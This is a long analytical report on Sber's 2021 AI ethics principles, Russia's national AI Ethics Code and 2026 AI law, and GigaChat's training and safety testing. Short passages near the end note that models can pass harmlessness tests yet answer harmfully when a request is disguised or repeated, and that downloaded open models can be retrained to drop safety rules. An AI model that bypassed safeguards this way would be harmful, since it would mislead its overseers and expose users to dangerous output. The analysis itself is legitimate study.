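# Sber's AI Ethics Principles and Russia's National AI Ethics Code

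## Sber and its five AI ethics principles of 2021

In March 2021 Sber, the group of companies built around Russia's largest bank, published five principles for the ethical use of artificial intelligence. Seven months later it was among the first to sign Russia's national Code of Ethics in the Field of AI. *AI Ethics Code*, on the Code's website, describes the Code as voluntary, nonbinding and limited to civil uses. Neither document carries a legal penalty, so how far they bind Sber depends on their wording and on the people who apply them.

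The Russian state is the bank's controlling shareholder, according to Sberbank's *Environmental, Social, Governance and Sustainability Policy* (2021), and the finance minister, Anton Siluanov, chaired its Supervisory Board in 2023. Its dividends help fund the federal budget. Western governments sanctioned the bank in early 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and it had to leave its European markets. Its profit fell by 75% that year but has since more than recovered. In *Sberbank Reports Record $22Bln Profit in 2025*, The Moscow Times reported a 2025 profit of 1.7 trillion roubles and 110.7 million retail customers in Russia and several former Soviet republics.

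Sber has turned itself into a technology group. Reuters reports in *Russia’s Sberbank* that its chief executive, Herman Gref, has made AI central to the bank's strategy while Russia adjusts to life without Western technology, and that the bank's IT budget for 2024–2026 is more than 450 billion roubles (about $5 billion). The group builds its own models, the best known of which is GigaChat, a family of language models with a chatbot. A newer model, GreenWAM, issues commands to robots and predicts how their surroundings will change, as CNews (2026) reported in October. In Sberbank's annual report for 2023, Gref wrote that AI was making 100% of retail lending decisions, so a rule about fairness or explanation at Sber affects anyone who applies there for a personal loan.

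### Soft law and safety frameworks

Lawyers call rules of this kind soft law, meaning written norms that guide conduct but carry no legal penalty. In July 2025, for example, the Bank of Russia sent financial institutions a code of ethics for AI, which it calls advisory in *Five principles for using AI* (2025). Sber's principles differ slightly because the company made them compulsory for its own staff and subsidiaries, but they remain soft law in relation to customers and the public.

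Developers have reasons to like this arrangement. The AI centre at MGIMO, Moscow's diplomatic university, observes in *Trajectories of Discussions on Ethics in the Field of AI* that they want an approach that puts people at the centre without hard restrictions on the technology. At a forum in autumn 2021, Vyacheslav Nikolaev, head of the telecoms company MTS, said that business should restrain itself without waiting for binding regulation (Kommersant, 2021). A company can write principles in months and change them when the technology changes, while a statute can take years. But the company can also interpret its voluntary principles generously or abandon them.

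Sber's 2021 text is a statement of principles, which also differs from what AI developers call a safety framework. A statement of principles names values, such as safety or fairness, and leaves whoever applies it to decide what those values require in practice. A safety framework names particular dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. It sets out how the developer will test for each one, what result counts as dangerous, and how the developer will respond, whether by adding safeguards, delaying release or perhaps halting training. Anyone can later compare the test results with these commitments. Sber's text predates GigaChat by two years, so it is unsurprising that it has no rules written for chatbots.

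### The five principles

The two English translations, *Sber developed AI ethics principles* (2021) and *Sber adopts artificial intelligence ethics principles*, differ in some of their qualifying words.

Under the first principle, Secure AI, AI at Sber is to be safe, manageable and controllable "to the fullest extent possible" ("as much as possible" in the other translation), which leaves Sber to judge what is possible. The next sentence states without qualification that Sber does not allow AI systems to get out of control or cause harm to humans. Taken literally, this commitment would be breached by one documented injury. But the text does not specify whether a customer whom a model wrongly refuses a mortgage has been harmed, and an outsider would need to learn of such cases to judge compliance. The principle adds that AI is never an end in itself and that the technology must enjoy the confidence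 of clients, employees and society. A pollster could measure confidence, but Sber named no level below which it would withdraw a system.

Sber's explainable AI principle requires less than its name suggests. Sber accepts responsibility for its use of AI and "strives to ensure maximum transparency, internal control and predictability". This commits Sber only to making an effort, so an outsider who finds a system opaque has not shown that Sber failed to try. The principle also does not entitle a person whom the bank refuses a loan to learn why. Alexander Vedyakhin, a first deputy chairman of Sberbank's Executive Board, set a stricter standard when he argued for a universal agreement on AI ethics. In the list that Mondo Visione published, algorithms must be "interpretable and traceable", where traceable means that somebody can reconstruct a decision afterwards.

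The rest of the second principle concerns data. Sber undertakes to respect privacy, confidentiality and trade secrets, and never to use AI for illegal processing of personal or corporate information. The last commitment is absolute, but it covers only what the law already forbids. Outsiders can check this part best, because regulators and courts apply data law regardless of Sber's principles. Protecting trade secrets can also conflict with transparency, and Sber gave no rule for such cases. The Bank of Russia's code is more concrete. It recommends that institutions tell clients when they are dealing with AI and let them refuse, and any customer could quickly check whether a bank does so.

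The principle of reliable AI has hardly any hedging and is worded more strongly than anything else in the document. In it, Sber states that it "ensures the stable and reliable functioning of AI systems", keeps its technical facilities at a proper level, provides "the highest level guarantees of all human rights and freedoms" and supports only lawful uses of AI. Sber's 2023 annual report puts the reliability of its main transactional services at 99.99%, but the principle contains no such figure for AI, neither an error rate nor a limit on downtime. An outsider can therefore check little beyond whether a service has failed. The guarantee of human rights is even harder to test, because Sber attached no procedure by which a person could invoke it.

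Under its Responsible AI principle, Sber says that it always focuses on the needs of clients and employees, and that AI "should be used to improve customer experience". That sentence doesn't mention anyone else, such as a person whose likeness appears in a generated picture. The next sentence might cover them, since Sber says there that it "takes into account and responsibly treats all concerns" about its AI. But the principle includes no address for concerns and no deadline for a reply. Sber does count complaints elsewhere, and its general compliance hotline received 2,432 queries in 2023. A similar count for AI would have given outsiders a figure to track.

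In the last principle, Fair AI, Sber says it uses AI "fairly and objectively and on a level playing field", again without a qualifier. The translations disagree on the second half of the principle. In one, Sber is "committed to ensuring" that AI benefits human development, while in the other it only "strives" for this. The larger difficulty is that different measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose that 90 of every 100 loan applicants from one city would repay, and 70 of every 100 from another. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 90% of the first group and 70% of the second. It would approve everyone who was going to repay, whichever city they came from, but the approval rates would still differ by 20 percentage points. Whether that is a level playing field depends on how the term is defined, and the principle does not define it.

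Bias can also enter an algorithm unintentionally. According to Kommersant, Alexander Krainov, who directs AI development at the technology company Yandex, said that a phone number or name left in the training data can reveal a person's country or nationality, and the algorithm adapts to it. Tests might catch this. In the same debate, Alexander Tormasov, rector of Innopolis University, proposed that a series of tests should back every claim that a technology is ethical. He was discussing an algorithm that approves credit regardless of sex and nationality, which is close to Sber's own business. Developers would have to keep the tests up to date, different people would write and run them, and a special commission would judge whether the results were acceptable. Sber's principle contains no such provisions, and outsiders cannot do this testing themselves without access to lending data.

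### The working group

To carry out the principles Sber formed a working group on AI ethics under its ESG committee, the committee for environmental, social and governance matters. The group has five tasks:

- It addresses disputed ethical questions about the development and use of AI.
- It helps to form a corporate ethic on AI among employees.
- It is responsible for implementing the principles at Sber.
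- On request, it examines the risks of using AI in Sber's work and assesses the effects together with the group's Risk Committee.
- It monitors how well the principles are working and how society perceives them.

The fourth task is the closest the document comes to a safety procedure. The Risk Committee's involvement gives it some weight, since that committee already considers the limits on the bank's other risks. But a review takes place "at the request of the internal customer", meaning a unit inside Sber, so a unit that is in a hurry or sees nothing wrong with its model does not have to ask for one. The published text does not expressly empower the working group to open a review unasked or to stop a launch. The group also assesses its own work, since it both implements the principles and monitors their effectiveness.

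Every company in the group must follow the principles, according to banks.am's *Sber becomes one of Russia’s first business groups to set AI ethics principles* (2021), which reported the Executive Board's approval of them. A breach would be hard to identify, however, because the text sets no threshold at which a system becomes unacceptable and requires no test before release. It also does not require anyone to publish results and sets no penalty for violations.

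Sber's sustainability policy, which the Supervisory Board approved in June 2021, sets firmer rules than its AI principles. It requires an action plan with target indicators, updated every year, and managers have performance goals tied to the sustainability system. Sber must revise the policy at least once every three years and report publicly on progress. AI appears in target 43 of 45, which commits Sber to contribute to the "ethical application" of research and new technology. The policy mentions thematic working groups under the ESG committee but does not name the one on AI ethics.

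Gref, who runs the bank, said that Sber had not found answers to some ethical problems, even after studying best practice abroad. He did not consider the principles perfect and expected to improve them and make them more specific with the help of outside experts. He also stressed that they were Sber's own and that the group was not imposing them on anyone else.

### Revisions and later bodies

More than five years after Sber adopted the principles, no revised version is publicly known, nor is any case that the working group has decided. Sber devotes little of its own reporting to the subject. Sberbank's *Sber Impact Report for 2021* lists seven policies on customer relations and sustainability, including charity and procurement, but not the AI principles. In the 2023 annual report, Sber assigned responsible units to nine sustainability topics, which include cybersecurity and business ethics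 but not AI ethics. The ESG committee met 11 times in 2023, mainly to discuss sustainability goals, internal documents, new products and large projects.

Outsiders have no decisions by the working group to judge, but it may still have been active. In November 2021 Kommersant reported Vedyakhin's remark that the bank's AI ethics committee was one of its most difficult, which suggests real arguments if he meant the working group. An advisory body for internal customers may also do useful work that nobody outside sees.

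More public information is available about a later body, the Human-Centered AI Center at Sberbank. According to *AI Ethics Advisory Council*, on the national Code's website, the centre's director, Andrey Neznamov, also chairs the Commission that oversees the Code. He was editor-in-chief of a White Paper on AI ethics, and its list of contributors (2025) includes two more of the centre's staff as editors, one of whom is the Commission's executive secretary. In these roles, the centre's staff work on rules for the whole country. It is unclear how the centre relates to the 2021 working group or whether it reviews Sber's own systems.

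Neznamov also sits on an advisory council on AI ethics with Archpriest Alexander Abramov, secretary of the Russian Orthodox Church's commission on bioethics. The Orthodox outlet Radonezh (2026) reported that Abramov met Vedyakhin on 28 November 2026 and called the council a joint project of the Church and Sber. The two sides discussed how to develop and introduce new technology with the Church's position in mind.

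Sber's most concrete later document is a model of cyber threats to AI systems, which it presented in April 2025. According to *Russia's First Cyber Threat Model for AI Systems Presented by Sberbank* (www1.ru, 2025), it describes 70 threats, from data preparation to the finished application. A safety framework starts with a list of named dangers, which the 2021 principles lacked. However, this list is meant to help companies find weak points in their systems, not to commit Sber to holding back an AI model.

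Even basic rules are still missing for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Kirill Tsarev, another first deputy chairman of the bank, said in November 2026 that the market needed to create a trusted environment for agents and define how they should work, as Petrova (2026) reported for the news agency ABN 24.

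## Russia's national AI ethics code and how it is carried out

Any organisation that builds or uses civil AI in Russia can sign the national Code, which Sber helped write. In December 2020, President Vladimir Putin called for a moral and ethical code for AI and said business and the professional community should help shape it, according to TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*. The AI Alliance, an industry association that includes Sber, then wrote the text with the government's Analytical Center and the Economic Development Ministry. More than 1,000 experts discussed the Code at bodies including the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, according to the Alliance's explainer on the Code.

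The first organisations signed the Code on 26 October 2021 at a forum in Moscow. They were the AI Alliance's six members (Sber, Yandex, the internet company VK, MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund) and several others, including the nuclear company Rosatom and the property site Cian. In an Alliance statement that day, Vedyakhin said that Sberbank had "considerably contributed" to the Code, but he did not specify which clauses. The Code was a form of self-regulation, but the Presidential Administration had supported its drafting, and the administration's first deputy chief of staff attended the signing along with Dmitry Chernyshenko, a deputy prime minister.

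### Scope and wording

The AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* covers only systems "used exclusively for civil (not military) purposes". Read literally, this would exclude a language model that the army also used, though the drafters may have meant to exclude only military systems. The Code also applies only to matters that Russian legislation and technical regulations do not yet cover, so its scope narrows whenever parliament passes a law on AI. Within these limits, the term "AI Actor" is broad, covering developers, data providers, operators, customers, foreign companies that serve people in Russia, and the people who write rules and standards for AI.

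The ethical part has 23 clauses under six headings:

1. The main priority is to protect people's interests and rights.
2. Those who create and use AI need to be conscious of their responsibility.
3. Humans always bear responsibility for the consequences of using AI.
4. AI should go where it will benefit people.
5. The interests of developing AI stand above those of competition.
6. Information about AI's development, capabilities and risks should be as open and truthful as possible.

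The Code's 23 clauses vary in how strongly they are worded. In the English translation, only seven use "must", and several of those cover things that few signatories would dispute, such as obeying Russian law, protecting personal data and using a system for its stated purpose. Many others use "should". Nine merely encourage AI Actors to act, including the clauses on outside risk assessment and on telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Even "must" is less binding than it seems, because organisations that join agree to follow the Code's "recommendations".

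### Discrimination, disclosure and human control

Under clause 1.4, AI Actors should verify that their algorithms and datasets "do not intentionally discriminate". This wording leaves out the accidental bias that Krainov described. The Alliance's own explainer gives the example of a recruiting tool that discriminated against women. About 60% of the candidates it selected were men, because of patterns in past hiring data. Only the clause's next sentence would cover such a tool, and it merely encourages developers to use methods that detect discrimination by race, gender, age, social and economic status and several other characteristics.

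The clause ends by exempting rules that an AI Actor explicitly declares for different groups of users. These rules do not count as discrimination, even if they sort users by these characteristics. The exception allows a bank to offer pensioners a cheaper loan, for example, which hardly anyone would want an ethics code to forbid. But it has no list of permitted characteristics and no test of whether a rule is justified, so a company could apparently declare a rule based on nationality and still comply with clause 1.4, although it might break the law.

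Clause 1.5 encourages AI Actors to assess the risks a system could pose to individuals, society and the state, and to monitor those risks over the long term. For critical applications, it encourages them to involve a neutral third party or an official body "in special cases". Such an assessment must not harm the system's performance or security, and it must protect the developer's trade secrets. The Code does not define a critical application or a special case, so in practice the developer would decide whether to involve an outsider.

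Clause 2.5 encourages AI Actors to tell users that they are interacting with an AI when this affects their rights and critical areas of their lives. Users should also be able to end the interaction. The explainer gives the example of an AI system that taught at a university for six months without any student realising it was an AI. The Commission says in the FAQ on the Code's website that disclosure is desirable and good for trust, but that a requirement to disclose "should not be applied universally", because it may be unjustified or the use of AI may already be obvious.

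The two texts are compatible, since clause 2.5 never called for universal disclosure. But the Commission's answer omits the one situation in which the Code does call for telling people, which is when their rights are at stake. A company that read only the answer could conclude that disclosure was entirely up to the company. The answer also gives no example of a case in which telling people would be unjustified.

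The title of clause 2.9 refers to controlling the recursive self-improvement of AI, meaning systems that build better versions of themselves, but the clause has no rule on this. It encourages developers to work together on ways of creating universal or "strong" AI and on preventing the threats it might bring. It also states that the use of strong AI should be under state control. The Code does not define strong AI beyond the word "universal", name a responsible state body or describe what control would involve. Because the provision on state control covers only the use of strong AI, its development is left to the companies.

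Clauses 3.1 and 3.2 deal with human control. AI Actors should provide "comprehensive human supervision", to an extent that depends on the system's purpose. This could mean keeping records of the system's work and of significant human decisions. People should also be able to cancel socially and legally significant decisions by an AI, or prevent it from making them, "where reasonably applicable". A bank could cite this phrase to argue that its staff cannot reasonably recheck millions of loan applications.

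The rule on responsibility is firmer. AI Actors should not hand moral choices over to an AI, and a person must always be responsible for the consequences of its work. That person can be a legal entity, so the rule does not require a company to name an individual responsible for a decision.

The Code goes further than Sber's principles on most of these points. Sber's principles do not cover disclosure, outside assessment or strong AI, and they do not list grounds of discrimination. Sber promised more on harm, though. It undertook without qualification not to let AI harm humans, while clause 2.4 of the Code is aimed at deliberate harm. A chatbot that gave somebody dangerous medical advice by mistake would breach Sber's principle but probably not clause 2.4. The Code's clause on precautions might apply, but only if the developer could reasonably have foreseen the danger.

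### A hypothetical example: a refused loan

Suppose a bank that has signed the Code uses a model to decide on personal loans, and the model rejects an application from a self-employed woman in a small town. Six of the Code's clauses are relevant.

| Clause | What the bank should do | What the applicant still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (encouraged) | Tell her that an AI is assessing her and let her end the interaction | A right to have a person assess her instead |
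| 1.4 (should; partly encouraged) | Check that the model does not discriminate intentionally | Firm protection if the model has learned by accident to mark down small towns, or if the bank has declared a separate rule for the self-employed |
| 1.5 (mostly encouraged) | Assess and monitor the model's risks, perhaps with an outsider's help | Access to the results |
| 3.1 (should) | Supervise the model and make it possible for a person to cancel its decision | A right to demand that somebody does so |
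| 3.2 (must) | Accept responsibility for the refusal | A remedy if the refusal was wrong |
| 6.1 (encouraged) | Give users credible information about the system's limitations | The reason for her own refusal |

If the bank does none of this, she can write to its AI ethics officer, assuming it has appointed one. She can also write to the Commission, which promises to review and answer every message and publishes its answers to the most important questions. The bank might dislike the publicity, but the Code has no procedure for reversing a decision or compensating an applicant, no penalties, and no clause on expelling signatories. The bank could ignore the Commission's reply and stay on the register. Any sanction would have to come from ordinary law, for instance if the bank had misused her personal data.

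### Officers, register and Commission

An organisation joins by applying to the Commission, which considers the application and keeps a public register of members. The Code sets no test for applicants. It encourages each signatory to appoint an AI ethics officer on joining or within two months, "whenever possible". The officer is responsible for carrying out the Code, answers questions about it, and can set up an internal ethics commission to consider disputed cases. The Code does not give the officer authority to delay a product, and the published description of Sber's working group did not mention such authority either.

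Sberbank's Andrey Neznamov chairs the Commission, and the AI Alliance runs its secretariat. Neznamov also writes about the field as a scholar. *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025), which he wrote with two Sberbank colleagues, analyses how Russia regulates AI. Sberbank has only one of the 23 seats on the Commission's published list. The other members include managers from Yandex and MTS, several academics, lawyers and an official from the government's Analytical Center. Large developers know the technology well, so it would be odd to exclude them from a body for self-regulation.

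The arrangement is harder to defend when the Commission has to judge its own members' employers. One of its working groups develops criteria for compliance and assesses whether signatories meet them. Neznamov is one of that group's six members, so he could have to assess Sberbank. The Code does not require him to step aside in that case, although the Commission may have adopted a separate rule that does. The website's list of past events is mostly signing ceremonies and includes no ruling against a named signatory.

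The Commission has been more active in giving advice. It has issued recommendations on self-driving cars, algorithmic transparency and digital simulations. Another working group collects examples of good practice. Signatories can also set up voluntary schemes to certify that their systems comply with the Code. A scheme with an independent assessor would give outsiders evidence they could check, but the Code does not require one.

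Organisations still have several reasons to join the Code. The Alliance's explainer lists a better reputation, more customer confidence and a channel for putting their views to the state. There may also be a financial benefit, since under the Code, joining and following it "may be taken into account when providing support measures". A ministry could therefore favour signatories when it awards grants, though the Code does not oblige it to. This would reward good conduct if somebody checked that signatories followed the Code. Without such checks, signing takes little effort, which leaves the Code open to the charge of ethics washing, or using ethical statements to look responsible without changing conduct.

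### Growth and codes for particular industries

Chernyshenko thought that up to 100 organisations might join by the end of 2021, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2021), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA. CNA expected that large companies already relying on AI might find the Code challenging to apply, but that the government's commitment could make it a norm in Russian business. Growth was slow at first, with about 30 signatories after the AI Journey conference that followed the signing. The total passed 200 in 2023 and had reached 1,294 by April 2026. Around a single technology congress, 423 organisations joined, about a third of the 2026 total. CNA was therefore right about the spread of the Code, at least on paper, but the register does not show whether signatories have changed how they build AI.

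The Alliance presented its White Paper at an AI Journey conference. The Code allows industries to add more specific rules, and organisations signed a code for medicine and healthcare in April 2025. In July, the Bank of Russia issued an advisory code for finance, which matters more to Sberbank. The central bank wants institutions to check the quality of their AI regularly and manage its risks. Stanislav Korop, then acting head of its financial technology department, said that soft regulation suited the Russian market best "at the current stage". In the loan example, the finance code would give the applicant a better argument than clause 2.5, because it recommends letting clients refuse AI and comes from the body that supervises the bank.

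A Sber company has since proposed rules that would go further than the national Code. In November 2026, SberInsurance called for a common code on AI in medical insurance, according to the Russian IT publisher Open Systems (2026). Natalia Kharina, who runs the company's medical insurance business, wants the code to specify which tasks insurers may leave to algorithms. Under the proposal, AI should not lead to unjustified refusals or delays in care, and insurers should regularly test their algorithms for errors and bias. The proposal also covers patient data, and clients would learn how AI influences decisions about them, who is responsible and how to appeal. The national Code gives refused borrowers no such way to appeal. SberInsurance still has to persuade the rest of the industry to support the proposal, which does not apply to Sberbank's loans.

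### The 2026 law on large models

Russia now also has a binding AI law, Federal Law No. 243-FZ, which Putin signed in July 2026. The first draft covered the whole AI market and divided liability among developers, operators and others. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), parliament dropped that division and narrowed the law to large foundation models. These are models with at least one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that can handle many tasks and serve as a basis for other software. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the result as a framework that acts mainly as an incentive to developers.

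The law creates two privileged categories, sovereign and national models. Only Russian entities may develop them, and they must run the models in Russian data centres and comply with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". National models may contain foreign open-source components, while sovereign models may not. In return, developers get access to state data, and the government can require certain sectors to use only these models. Goncharuk (2026) reported in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta that an official at the Digital Development Ministry named Sber's GigaChat as an example of a sovereign model. Sber therefore stands to benefit from the law as well as having to comply with it.

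Those duties begin on 1 March 2027. Developers of sovereign and national models will have to take security measures, set operating rules and keep enough technical documentation to assess whether the model is safe to use. Other developers of large models will not have these obligations. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) describes the labelling of AI-made audio and video as compulsory, but the lawyers Kurbanov and Mikheeva (2026), in *Russia adopted its first AI law*, explain that users may choose whether to add a label, while model owners and large online platforms must make labelling possible. They add that the authorities have not yet set specific penalties for breaking the law.

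Much else is still undecided. The law's general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, but the ministry did not release draft by-laws for public discussion until November, CNews reported. Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the lower house, said deputies would have to return to the main provisions before the end of the year (State Duma, 2026).

The national Code applies only where legislation does not, so the law removes some matters from its scope. If a model like GigaChat gains sovereign status, securing and documenting it will become legal duties for Sber rather than recommendations. Most of the clauses discussed above are unaffected, because the new duties do not cover discrimination, telling people they are dealing with an AI, or letting a human cancel a decision. The law would also do little for the refused borrower, because a model that can only score loan applications is not a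 large foundation model, whatever its size. Even if the bank had built its scoring system on a large model, the duties would concern that model's safety and not her refusal. The government still promotes the Code, and Chernyshenko spoke about it at an international youth festival two weeks after the law took effect (RT, 2026).

A separate draft law could reduce the Code's role much more. In October 2026 experts published a bill on the safe use of AI systems, which Bobrov (2026) described in Rossiyskaya Gazeta. It would let people refuse to deal with an AI in certain cases and require a human to review significant decisions. If a loan refusal counted as significant, the applicant could insist on what clauses 2.5 and 3.1 only recommend. Critics of such rules point to how fast the technology changes. Valentin Malykh, who leads language-model development at an MTS subsidiary, told the newspaper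 that leading new models now appear every week, while a bill in the last parliament took about half a year to pass. That is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but a borrower's right to human review would not need rewriting for each new model. Bobrov also warned that the cost of tests and legal advice could burden small developers more than the largest companies, which would include Sber.

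## What Sber discloses about GigaChat and its other models

*GigaChat Family*, a June 2025 paper by the GigaChat team, provides the most detailed public evidence on how Sber trains a chatbot. Sber has since replaced the models the paper describes, so the test scores are for older systems.

### The models and their developer

Sber launched GigaChat in 2023. The paper covers the second generation, led by GigaChat 2 MAX, and three smaller models that anyone can download. In November 2025 Sber released two GigaChat 3 models for download, the larger with 702 billion parameters, according to ai-sage's *GigaChat3* (2025), the team's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra followed in July 2026, and in September CNews reported a version that reasons before it answers.

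GigaChat 4 came out on 26 November 2026 with 708 billion parameters, as Antipov (2026) reported for the Russian site SecurityLab. It can plan a task, use outside software and work alone for several hours, according to a company announcement on ITWeb, *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026). In Sber's comparison with Chinese models and one from the French company Mistral, GigaChat 4 came first in Russian-language dialogue. The comparison included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

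Sber also makes Kandinsky, which generates images and video. Four days after GigaChat 4, CNews reported that Sberbank had built GigaCode Agentic, a model that writes and repairs software. The bank's cybersecurity department helped train it to find vulnerabilities. Because this skill can help attackers break into software as well as help defenders repair it, a safety framework would normally require tests for misuse, but the Sber principles do not require them.

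The GigaChat team gives its affiliation as SaluteDevices, a Moscow company. This matters because the Sber principles bind only companies in the group, which Sberbank's annual report defines as the bank and its subsidiaries. CNews (2026) reported in September that SaluteDevices is the legal name of SberDevices, whose general director came from Sberbank's technology division. It also called the company's Chinese unit a subsidiary of Sber. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, a smart-home industry body, describes SberDevices as part of the "Sber ecosystem" on its member page *Sberbank*.

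In 2024, however, www1.ru called SberDevices a "Sber partner", which could mean it is a separate company. Sber has also moved digital businesses out of the group before. In May 2022, after Western sanctions, it sold its streaming and cloud services to a new company that reportedly had no affiliation with it (The Moscow Times, 2022). SaluteDevices probably belongs to the group, but none of these reports identifies its shareholders, so its legal position is unconfirmed.

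The principles should cover GigaChat because they apply to Sber's use of AI and Sber offers GigaChat to its customers. Andrey Belevtsev, a senior vice president of the bank, calls GigaChat "our family of proprietary generative models" in the AI Alliance's *Sberbank Summarized the Company's Research Activities in 2025* (2026), and the GigaChat team thanks him for strategic guidance. But if SaluteDevices is legally separate from Sber, the principles might not bind its engineers while they train the models.

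### How people teach GigaChat what a good answer is

Like other language models, GigaChat first learned to predict text, in its case from web pages, books, scientific articles and computer code. At that stage a model can continue a passage but has not learned to hold a helpful or safe conversation, so developers train it again on examples of good answers.

Professional "AI trainers" compare answers from several versions of GigaChat and select the best. *GigaChat Family* lists safety among their criteria, along with factual accuracy, attention to context and following instructions. It does not define safety or explain what trainers should do when the criteria conflict, for example when an answer that follows a user's instructions perfectly is also the most dangerous one.

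The team publishes a breakdown of the roughly 250,000 training examples for one of the open models, GigaChat-A3B-instruct. General knowledge makes up 34%, science 16% and text editing 12%. The categories add up to 100%, and none is labelled safety. The 10% labelled as chats may include examples of refusing dangerous requests, but the breakdown doesn't show how many.

In the next stage, preference training, the team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request, one better and one worse. Training makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely, compared with a fixed copy of the model from before this stage.

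The ordinary method rewards the model for widening the relative gap between the two answers, even if the good answer becomes less likely. For example, it rewards a change that halves the probability of the good answer and cuts that of the bad answer to a tenth of what it was. The GigaChat team found that this led to invented facts and instability, so it changed the formula to put more weight on improving good answers and added a term to keep training stable.

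Preference training can make a model safer if the pairs teach it to avoid harmful answers. The paper does not state how many of GigaChat's pairs did this. It does acknowledge that the models learned to prefer "long and aesthetically pleasing chat responses", which some users may find wordy.

### The ethical statement and the "censorship filter"

In its ethical statement, the team writes that its research should not contribute to censorship, disinformation or discriminatory content, or infringe people's right to information. The team adds that, to prevent misuse, the API (the connection through which other companies' software uses the models) includes a "censorship filter" against "inappropriate content".

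The wording is awkward but may not be contradictory, because the team may have meant only content moderation. Many developers filter out things like instructions for making weapons. Readers can't tell whether the filter also amounts to censorship without knowing what it blocks, and the paper does not define "inappropriate", list the blocked subjects or report how often the filter stops a harmless question.

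The filter also covers only the API, so a person who downloads an open model and runs it on their own computer does not have to use it. According to the paper, the MIT licence permits commercial use, re-hosting and further training "without restrictions". Without breaching the licence, a user could therefore build the kind of censorship tool that the ethical statement rejects. Sber released GigaChat 4 under the same licence.

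The team also acknowledges that because the training data for its proprietary models is closed, the results "cannot be independently replicated or verified". Outsiders can still query these models through the API and score the answers, but they cannot retrain the models to find out which data or training choice produced a result, or check whether the training data included test questions.

### What the ruHHH scores measure

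The paper's only safety scores come from ruHHH, a test in the Russian benchmark MERA that measures how well a model recognises honest, helpful and harmless behaviour. The weakest models score just under 0.5 out of 1 on harmlessness, about what guessing between two answers would produce. The table shows selected results.

| Model | Honest | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 0.705 | 0.797 | 0.948 |
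| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.836 | 0.881 | 0.966 |
| GigaChat 2 MAX | 0.803 | 0.831 | 0.948 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.820 | 0.864 | 0.931 |
| GPT-4o | 0.852 | 0.729 | 0.862 |
| GigaChat-A3B-instruct 1.5 (with DPO) | 0.689 | 0.831 | 0.793 |
| GigaChat-A3B-instruct | 0.689 | 0.780 | 0.759 |
| GigaChat-A3B-base | 0.574 | 0.593 | 0.552 |

GigaChat 2 MAX equalled the human baseline on harmlessness and scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All the harmlessness scores in the table are consistent with a test of 58 questions, which would mean that GigaChat 2 MAX got 55 right and Claude got 54, a difference too small to rank the two models.

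Comparing Sber's own models is more informative. On the same assumption, GigaChat-A3B-instruct got 44 questions right, 11 fewer than GigaChat 2 MAX. The open model, which people can run without the API filter, was thus clearly worse at recognising harmless answers. Version 1.5 got two more questions right, so preference training may have helped a little, but the difference could easily be chance.

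Even a perfect score would not show that a chatbot behaves safely. A model may recognise the harmless answer in a test and still give a harmful one when a user disguises the request or keeps asking. The test also does not measure whether the API filter works or whether the chatbot refuses to answer reasonable questions. The test was designed for conversation, but GigaChat 4 can take more than a hundred steps on its own, any of which might delete a file or send data to the wrong place.

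MERA and GigaChat also share contributors. Alena Fenogenova, first author of the 2024 paper that introduced MERA, supervised research and worked on evaluation for GigaChat. Nikita Savushkin, another MERA author, worked on GigaChat's fine-tuning data. The AI Alliance, which includes Sber, hosts the MERA leaderboard on its website. None of this shows that the team biased the test in GigaChat's favor, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat GigaChat 2 MAX on MERA overall. But an evaluation by people who didn't work on GigaChat would be stronger evidence.

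MERA's *GigaChat Lite* (2024), an entry for an earlier model, lists ruHHH among the tasks that do not count towards the overall rating, so developers have little to gain on the leaderboard from a good score. That model scored 0.753 on ruHHH as a whole, while GigaChat 2 MAX averages about 0.86 over the three categories. An undated MERA entry by the GigaChat team shows 0.871.

### Safety documents for later models

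GigaChat 4 has no publicly known safety evaluation or system card, a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Sber's launch announcement includes scores for programming, dialogue and work as an agent, but no safety test results.

Sber publishes technical information about its open models. ai-sage's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* has benchmark results and instructions for running the model, and ai-sage's *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* covers the hardware and software that model needs. This information helps companies install GigaChat, but a programming benchmark does not measure how a model responds to someone planning a fraud.

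Sberbank published an updated threat model for AI systems in July 2026, according to CNews. Readers would still need test results to know how well GigaChat withstands the listed threats.

The newest rules concern AI agents in software development. At the conference where Sber presented GigaChat 4, the Council on Generative Software Development issued a manifesto under which agents do the work while a person stays responsible. That person sets the goal, grants permissions, accepts the result and can stop the agent. Kirill Menshov, a senior vice president of Sberbank who chairs the council, and Maksut Shadayev, the digital development minister, were among the first to sign. Companies that join must follow four principles, which cover the origin of changes, the agent's authority, verification and security, and measurable results. These principles are closer to working rules than anything in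 the 2021 text, but they cover only one use of AI.

### GigaChat and the five principles

*GigaChat Family* does not mention the Sber principles, and no public Sber document is known to apply them to a named model. Outsiders therefore have to compare the models with the principles themselves.

**Secure AI.** The trainers' safety ratings and the API filter are evidence that Sber tries to prevent harm. Its promise not to let AI systems get out of control is harder to reconcile with open models. Sber cannot recall downloaded copies of GigaChat 4 or stop people from training them to ignore safety rules, though it can switch off its own chatbot. An advantage of openness is that independent researchers can now run the safety tests that Sber has not published.

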